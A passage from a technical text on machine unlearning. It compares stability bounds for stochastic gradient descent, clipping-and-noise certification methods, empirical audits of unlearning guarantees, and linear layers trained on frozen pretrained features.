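The table gives the resulting bounds on the expected change in loss at any test point after $T$ steps. The values use $L = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and ten passes over the data ($T = 100{,}000$). The step size is $\eta_t = 1/t$, except for the strongly convex bound, which requires a constant step size and does not depend on $T$.

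| Loss | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | $\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_t \eta_t$ | 0.0024 for $\beta = 1$ |
| $\lambda$-strongly convex | $\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$ | 0.2 for $\lambda = 0.001$ |
| Non-convex, $\eta_t \le c/t$, with $q = \beta c$ | $\frac{q+1}{q\,(n-1)}\,\big(2cL^2\,T^{q}\big)^{1/(q+1)}$ | 0.089 for $\beta = 1$, 4.1 for $\beta = 10$ |

The strongly convex bound is the same as the one for exact minimisers. It is tighter than the convex bound only once the step sizes add up to more than $1/\lambda$, so in short training runs the number of steps limits the movement more than the penalty does. For a label flip under logistic loss, a step on the changed example adds at most $\eta_t\|x\|$ to the distance instead of $2\eta_tL$, which halves the convex bound.

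The non-convex proof relies on the time before training first picks the changed example. Training picks it within the first $t_0$ steps with probability at most $t_0/n$, and until then the two runs are identical. Afterwards the gap can grow by a factor of up to $(T/t_0)^{\beta c}$. With $\beta c = 10$, training ten times as long can multiply the gap by ten billion. The proof uses the $t_0$ that best balances this growth against the chance of picking the changed example earlier. The theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, so the value of 4.1 is vacuous. With constants ignored, the bound at $\beta c = 10$ shrinks as the dataset grows only if $T$ grows more slowly than $n^{1.1}$. For 10,000 examples, $n^{1.1}$ steps is about two and a half passes over the data.

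Weight decay replaces $\beta$ with $\beta - \lambda$ in this bound. A decay of 0.0005, common for image networks, lowers a $\beta$ of 10 to 9.9995. Hardt and colleagues prove that each step shrinks the gap once $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, but a penalty that large damages the fit, as in the two-weight network.

The argument also needs the examples to be chosen at random. Full-batch gradient descent uses the changed example at every step, so the change affects training from the start, and they could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses.

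In experiments, models move less than this theory allows. Hardt and Recht trained two copies of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on versions of the ImageNet photograph collection that differed in one example. The distance between the copies grew less than proportionally with training time. Their theoretical analysis cannot establish this slower growth.

### Guarantees close to a minimum

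A non-convex objective can still curve upwards around one of its minima. The earlier guarantee for a particular dataset required the new objective to have a gradient of norm below $r\kappa$ at the old model, and curvature of at least $\kappa$ only within distance $r$ of it. The guarantee also applies to networks under these conditions, but it shows only that the new objective has some minimum within distance $r$ of the old model, and training from scratch may reach a different minimum.

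The guarantee can be limited to very small label changes. At a minimum of the two-weight network with $y = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the curvature is about 2 in the direction that changes the prediction and only $2\lambda = 0.002$ in the direction where $u$ rises and $v$ falls. A move of 0.0014 can reduce the smaller curvature to zero, so even the best choice of $r$ covers label changes only up to about $\lambda^2/2$, or 0.0000005. Yet changing the label from 1 to 0.99 moves this minimum smoothly by 0.0071. The guarantee is weak because it uses the smallest curvature in any direction, although changing the label moves the weights in the steep direction.

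*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier unlearning methods for non-convex losses rely on similar conditions. One requires the objective to have a unique minimiser, and another also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at that minimiser to be known. Ordinary networks have no unique minimiser, because swapping two hidden units together with their weights changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

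### Clipping the trained model

Clipping the weights limits how far apart two models can be without any assumption about the loss. If the weight vector is longer than a chosen radius $C_0$, the engineer scales it down to that length. Any two clipped models are then at most $2C_0$ apart, regardless of the data or training. Output perturbation can use this distance as its sensitivity, and Koloskova and colleagues treat the resulting method as a baseline. With $C_0 = 30$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each weight has standard deviation 291, although the whole weight vector has length at most 30. Clipping the spam filter at the largest norm it can have would give a distance of 74.5, compared with the convex bound of 0.2.

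Their own methods spread the noise over many steps of further training on the retained data. In one version, each step clips the gradient to norm $C_1$, applies weight decay and adds noise. Without the noise, the distance between two runs with step size $\eta$ satisfies

$$r_{t+1} \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,r_t + 2\eta C_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_T \le 2C_0(1-\eta\lambda)^T + \frac{2C_1}{\lambda}.$$

Weight decay gradually removes the influence of the starting point, leaving the non-convex bound $2L/\lambda$ with the clipping threshold in place of $L$. The closed-form noise formula for this version requires $\eta\lambda$ to be between ½ and 1, so weight decay shrinks every weight by at least half at each step.

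In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) found that this kind of noisy training cut the accuracy of a small image transformer, ViT-Tiny, from 88% to below 20% on CIFAR-10. Another 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore the lost accuracy.

They also argue that a certificate covering every starting model is too strong to be useful, because it also covers a network with random weights. If unlearning from the trained network gives a poor model 5% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$, the same number of steps from random weights gives a poor model at most about 14% of the time. Unlearning could then hardly be both accurate and much faster than retraining, because running it on random weights would be a fast way to retrain. The argument assumes that reaching a good model 86% of the time takes about as long as reaching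 one 95% of the time.

Dolgova and Stich therefore replace $2C_0$ with an estimate of the distance between the network trained on all the data and the one trained without the deleted part. They trained ten such pairs for each setting, with the same starting weights, random seeds and data order within each pair, and chose a cautious value from the measured distances.

| Network and dataset | Random 10% of examples deleted | One whole class deleted |
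|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.5 | 3 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 50 |

They report that real distances are much smaller than the clipping diameter, though they give no value of $C_0$ for these networks. If $C_0$ were 30, the diameter would be 60, which is 240 times the ViT-Tiny distance of 0.25 but only slightly more than the ResNet-18 distance. Their ResNet-18 experiments used $\varepsilon = 165{,}000$, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

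The estimates are also measured rather than proved. If one pair in four exceeded the chosen distance, ten pairs would still all fall below it about 6% of the time. The distance depends on the training recipe too. On MNIST, changing the learning rate noticeably changed the distance while accuracy stayed similar.

To reduce the damage from noise, Dolgova and Stich add it to one block of weights at a time. When they deleted one digit class from MNIST at $\varepsilon = 75$, test accuracy was 88%, compared with 14% when they added noise to all weights at once and 89% after retraining. However, a formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 75$ is extremely weak.

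### Auditing the guarantees

An audit attacks the unlearned model and measures how much information leaks. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and split them into batches. In each run they trained a small network on the other images plus a random half of the batches, then unlearned that half. An attacker who knew the starting weights and the data order inspected the unlearned model and guessed which batches had been in training. Guessing better than chance proves a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

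For a version of the clipping method that clips the whole weight vector at every noisy step, the audit gave a lower bound of about 0, even where the certificate guaranteed only $\varepsilon \le 100{,}000$. The certificate may be extremely loose, but this audit cannot show by how much, because it used six batches, and even ten runs of perfect guesses would then prove only $\varepsilon \ge 4$. It is also unsurprising that the attacker failed, because the audited settings started with a clipping limit of 30 and ended up clipping the weights to a norm of about 0.2, which discards most of what the network had learned.

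The audit also covered rewind-to-delete, which returns to an earlier saved copy of the network, trains it on the retained data and adds noise. Its proof requires full-batch gradient descent, and the noise grows exponentially with the length of training. Sarmasarkar and colleagues kept training short and started from a network with an accuracy of about 4%.

Methods without a valid certificate did much worse. Simply continuing to train on the retained data gave a lower bound of around 80. The largest, 142.5, came from a Newton-step method whose proof, according to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, assumes a convex loss. More noise lowered this bound, but at a heavy cost in accuracy:

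| Noise per weight | Lower bound on $\varepsilon$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 19% |

They then audited two methods on convex losses, placing the data to make the certificates as tight as possible. The methods were output perturbation with clipping on linear regression, and the Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues on a cubic loss with one parameter.

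| Certified $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound, output perturbation | Lower bound, Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 2.3 |

With 200,000 test samples, 10.2 is the highest value that could be proven. For output perturbation, the certificate at $\varepsilon = 5$ is within a factor of about 3.4 of the demonstrated leakage. The contrast with networks is partly due to a stronger attack, because the model had so few parameters that the attacker could work directly on the weights.

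Convexity alone does not make a certificate tight. On logistic regression, the Newton step's largest measured error was 0.00003 times its worst-case bound, and the audit again found nothing. The clipping bound was fairly tight in the linear regression because the 400 deleted points pulled the model in the opposite direction from the other 600. A clipping bound is tighter when the data can push two trained models towards opposite sides of the ball.

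### Linear layers on frozen features

The convex bound still applies to one common use of modern networks. An engineer freezes a pretrained network's weights, uses the network to turn each input $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and trains only a linear layer on top, with a convex loss and an L2 penalty. The objective is then strongly convex in the trained weights, and every earlier result holds with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. The DINOv2 measurements described earlier used this setup.

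The earlier softmax bound of 0.141 for one changed label still holds if the features have norm 1 and $n$ and $\lambda$ are the same as for the spam filter, however many parameters the frozen network has. Freezing works because it keeps the curvature from falling below $\lambda$. In the two-weight network, for example, the curvature in $v$ is $u^2+\lambda$ when $u$ is fixed.

When a label changes, the features only have to be independent of the labels. A network pretrained on other data meets this condition. So does one pretrained without labels on the same inputs, because changing a label doesn't change its features. Deleting an example could change the features, however, because its input may have shaped them. The condition also fails if the engineer uses the labels to choose between pretrained networks or to decide when to stop pretraining.

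The bound doesn't help if the features come from training on the changed labels. Full retraining would change the features of all $n$ examples, which is equivalent to replacing the linear layer's whole dataset. The bound for $n$ replacements is $2L/\lambda$, the same as for an arbitrary non-convex loss, and it doesn't cover the change in the features.

Retraining only the last layer can even leave the old label recoverable from the frozen weights. If both weights of the two-weight network are trained on the label 1, and only $v$ is then retrained on the corrected label 0.5, the prediction becomes 0.4995, close to the 0.499 that full retraining would give. But the frozen weight is still $u = \sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so anyone who knows $\lambda$ can recover the old label by computing $u^2+\lambda = 1$.
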